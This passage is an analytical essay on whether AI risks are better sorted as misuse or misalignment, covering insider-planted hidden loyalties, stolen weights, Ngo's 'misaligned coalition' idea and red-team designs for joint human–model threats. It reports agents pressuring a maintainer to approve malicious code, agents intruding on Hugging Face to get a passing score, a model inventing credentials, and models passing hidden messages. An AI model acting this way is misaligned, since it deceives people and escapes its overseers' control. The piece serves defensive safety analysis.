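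The recruit doesn't have to be malicious either. In AISI's tests, an agent pressed a maintainer to approve malicious code. If the maintainer had given in, an honest person would have supplied the opportunity, and no background check would have revealed the risk. Requiring a second person's approval works against both bribery and deception, but only if that person checks the facts independently, because otherwise the model can tell both people the same story.

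### An insider who leaves something behind

An employee who turns against the company has already passed its identity checks. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count the people who have each kind of access. A developer can also limit what each person can do alone. Shah and colleagues want few people to be able to access the model weights on their own authority. They suggest that staff do their ordinary work through interfaces, which the developer can then secure.

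Insiders can also change the model. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes users, who can only try to talk a system into doing harm, from designers, who could build one they can easily misuse, or could alter a safe one to serve their own goals.

Suppose an engineer secretly trains a model to favour a certain company and then resigns. Months later, when the engineer no longer has an account, the model reviews security software and deliberately overlooks a flaw that the company could exploit. This is misuse, since the engineer intended the harm, but it also looks like misalignment, since nobody told the model to overlook the flaw.

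An engineer who gives a model a hidden loyalty to a company needs an opportunity only once, during training. The model needs one later, when it gets work that affects that company. Closing the engineer's account on their last day is too late, because the engineer has already used the opportunity. To catch the problem, the developer needs records of who changed the training, tests that might reveal the loyalty, or somebody else to review the software.

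### Weights in a thief's hands

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the designers' position. They expect people to attempt such theft because training a leading model already cost about $100 million, and even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered serious breaches.

The theft may also give the model an opportunity. The developer's sandboxes and monitors stay on its own servers. If the thief connects the model to the internet and leaves it running overnight, a misaligned model can act on much more than it could before. But if the thief is an intelligence service that runs the model on an isolated network, the model may have less to act on than it had at the company. The developer's safety case can't settle whether the model has more opportunity after the theft, because it describes the model running on the developer's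 systems.

Evidence about the model's motives may no longer apply after the theft either, since the thief can cheaply retrain the model. A thief who wants to use the model will also provide computers to run it on and a way to keep access to them, which a model that copied itself out without help would have to find on its own.

### The case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo thinks examples like these are a reason to stop dividing risks into misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, offered "in the spirit of a provocation", Ngo argues that the distinction made more sense when AI systems were tools. Once they are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself, and everything that happens after that instruction may look just like misalignment.

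The spying campaign fits this description well. To one of the target companies, Claude's intrusion must have looked much like the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Hugging Face didn't need to know what the agents wanted to defend itself against them.

Ngo finds that many technical problems in misalignment have counterparts in misuse. Monitoring a model requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring its users. Detecting a model that will suddenly switch to a different goal resembles detecting a backdoor, because in both cases certain inputs radically change the model's behaviour. Models that pass one another hidden messages raise much the same problem as jailbreaks, in which the harmful input usually comes from a person. With the engineer's hidden loyalty, the counterparts are the same problem, and a researcher looking for it wouldn't need to decide whether it was misuse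 or misalignment.

Ngo also argues that the two categories are too crude for governance. He believes that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists who get hold of openly released models. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it, so someone mainly worried about them might favour open release because it helps defenders. Misalignment also covers very different threats, such as a misaligned model on a server in the Bahamas, one that a company offers to a million people, and one in use throughout a major military.

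Ngo's alternative is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans might be in charge, or the AIs, or nobody might know which. Ngo thinks this doesn't matter for most technical and governance work, and that the coalition's size matters more. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI being too widely available, while people who fear large ones worry about a few actors controlling it. Ngo would like the AI safety field to avoid splitting into two camps over this.

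The technical argument is convincing about research tools, but less so about evidence and remedies. One program may be able to search for both backdoors and hidden goals. But a company that monitors its customers thoroughly might not monitor its own agents at all, as OpenAI's incomplete coverage before the summer suggests. Some of the easiest remedies also apply at the first step, which Ngo wants to de-emphasise. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, but after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had no malicious customer to ban and had to halt its research model instead.

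The governance argument seems right, but it supports drawing more distinctions. If the threat depends on who is acting and where the model is running, a regulator should ask about both. The new category also leaves out some of the cases that make the old ones look inadequate, such as OpenAI's agents, which were trying to get a passing score rather than power.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a conclusion that counts against Ngo's. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they analyse how AI could lead to extinction, collapse or a permanent loss of human control. They accept that misalignment, harmful use and organisational failure can interact, but deny that this justifies combining them in one universal risk equation. Harmful use may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, while misalignment may involve inadequate containment. They therefore want separate evidence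 for each step towards a catastrophe.

### When reducing one risk increases the other

Merging the two risks would also make it hard to ask whether a measure against one makes the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this often happens. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that are much better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI tries to do what certain people want, and those people could use it to dominate everybody else, which would require an AI that follows orders reliably.

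They think this dilemma can be avoided. An AGI aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would not ignore any of those people's interests. Alignment also comes in degrees, and it can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its owners' current goals, while a dynamically aligned one adapts as those goals change, which makes it better suited to long and complicated plots. In principle, then, researchers could find methods that prevent a takeover without making misuse easier.

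In practice, they expect a tradeoff between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse. Training on human feedback makes models more helpful and honest, which also makes them more useful to people seeking dangerous information. For example, the spies who used Claude would presumably have been better served if it hadn't invented credentials. Developers also train models to be harmless, but users keep finding ways around that training.

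How much a technique adds to the risk of misuse depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can send a model a prompt can try a jailbreak. Retraining it on different feedback requires at least fine-tuning access, and only designers or people with the weights can currently insert new representations into its internal activity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider freely available weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse.

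Suppose a developer improves its training so that the model reliably does what the company wants, including refusing to help criminals. The model is now less likely to sabotage the company and less useful to a malicious customer. But it may be more useful to a corrupt executive, or to a thief who can retrain it to serve a new owner. A single estimate of the combined risk from humans and AIs might hardly change, so the company wouldn't learn from it that it should now spend more on weight security and less on watching for sabotage. Limiting what the model can act on wouldn't help the executive or the thief in this way, because it doesn't make the model more obedient. This fits the paper's conclusion, which recommends robustness, methods of controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance.

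### Which agents need which openings

Even if misuse and misalignment blur together, one can still ask of each harmful act which agents need which openings. The answers for the five cases are fairly clear:

| Harmful act | What people needed | What the model needed | An opening to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying with Claude | Accounts that lasted long enough | Hacking tools, which the spies supplied | The accounts |
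| Reaching the wallet developers at Binance | Control of an employee's computer | A connection to systems that mattered | The tool's reach |
| Copying weights out with a recruit's help | Computers to receive them, or the right to copy them | A way to contact the recruit | Unapproved copying and transfers |
| Planting a hidden loyalty | Access to training, once | Later work that affects the favoured company | Unreviewed changes to training |
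| Using stolen weights | A way past the developer's security | Whatever the thief connects it to | Access to the weights |

Readers can fill in the fourth row without deciding whether the hidden loyalty is misuse or misalignment. But the question gets harder if a person and a model work together so closely that neither has a separate plan. For example, a trader and an AI agent might develop a fraud over several weeks. The trader suggests something vague, the agent makes it workable, the trader changes it, and in the end nobody can tell whose idea it was.

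On Michael Bratman's account of joint action, two people share an intention when, roughly, each intends that they do something together by way of the other's intention and compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The spies and Claude fall well short of that, because the spies concealed the plan. The trader and the agent may come closer, if "intends" has the same thin sense as "trying".

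Participants who share an intention still have separate opportunities, though. The trader has a login at the bank and the agent has a connection to the market. Taking away either could stop the fraud, whoever thought of it.

A claim about opportunity can be about a pair or a larger group, which may be able to do what none of its members can do alone. If a developer shows that neither a malicious employee nor the model can copy the weights alone, it still has to show that they can't do it together.

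A red team could test this by pairing a malicious tester with an obedient model, then pairing a model trained to pursue a harmful goal with a tester who plays a trusting employee, and finally letting the malicious tester and the harmful model cooperate. Testing every combination is impractical for larger groups, because ten participants can form 1,023 combinations, counting those of one. Looking for a barrier that every combination would have to get past, such as a single monitored exit from the servers that hold the weights, is more practical. Ngo is right that nobody needs to know who is in charge at a barrier like that.

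One agent can also act in another's name, which Kirk Ludwig has analysed as proxy agency. When a spokesperson announces a merger, the company has announced it, because the company gave the spokesperson that role. An AI tool that works under an employee's login is in a similar position, since other computers may treat its requests as the employee's own. They will do so no matter who is instructing the tool, which makes it worth hijacking. An inventory of a tool's affordances should therefore include the permissions of everyone it can act for.

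Motives may be hardest to assign in organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group can reach a conclusion that every one of its members rejects. Suppose two employees and a model review payments, and the company pays if separate majorities agree that the payment is due, that it is legal, and that the company can afford it. If each reviewer objects to a different condition, all three think the company should not pay, but each condition still gets two votes, so the company pays. It would be pointless to ask which of them wanted the payment made, but the money left a particular account under a particular authorisation, so one can still find out what made the payment possible and change it.
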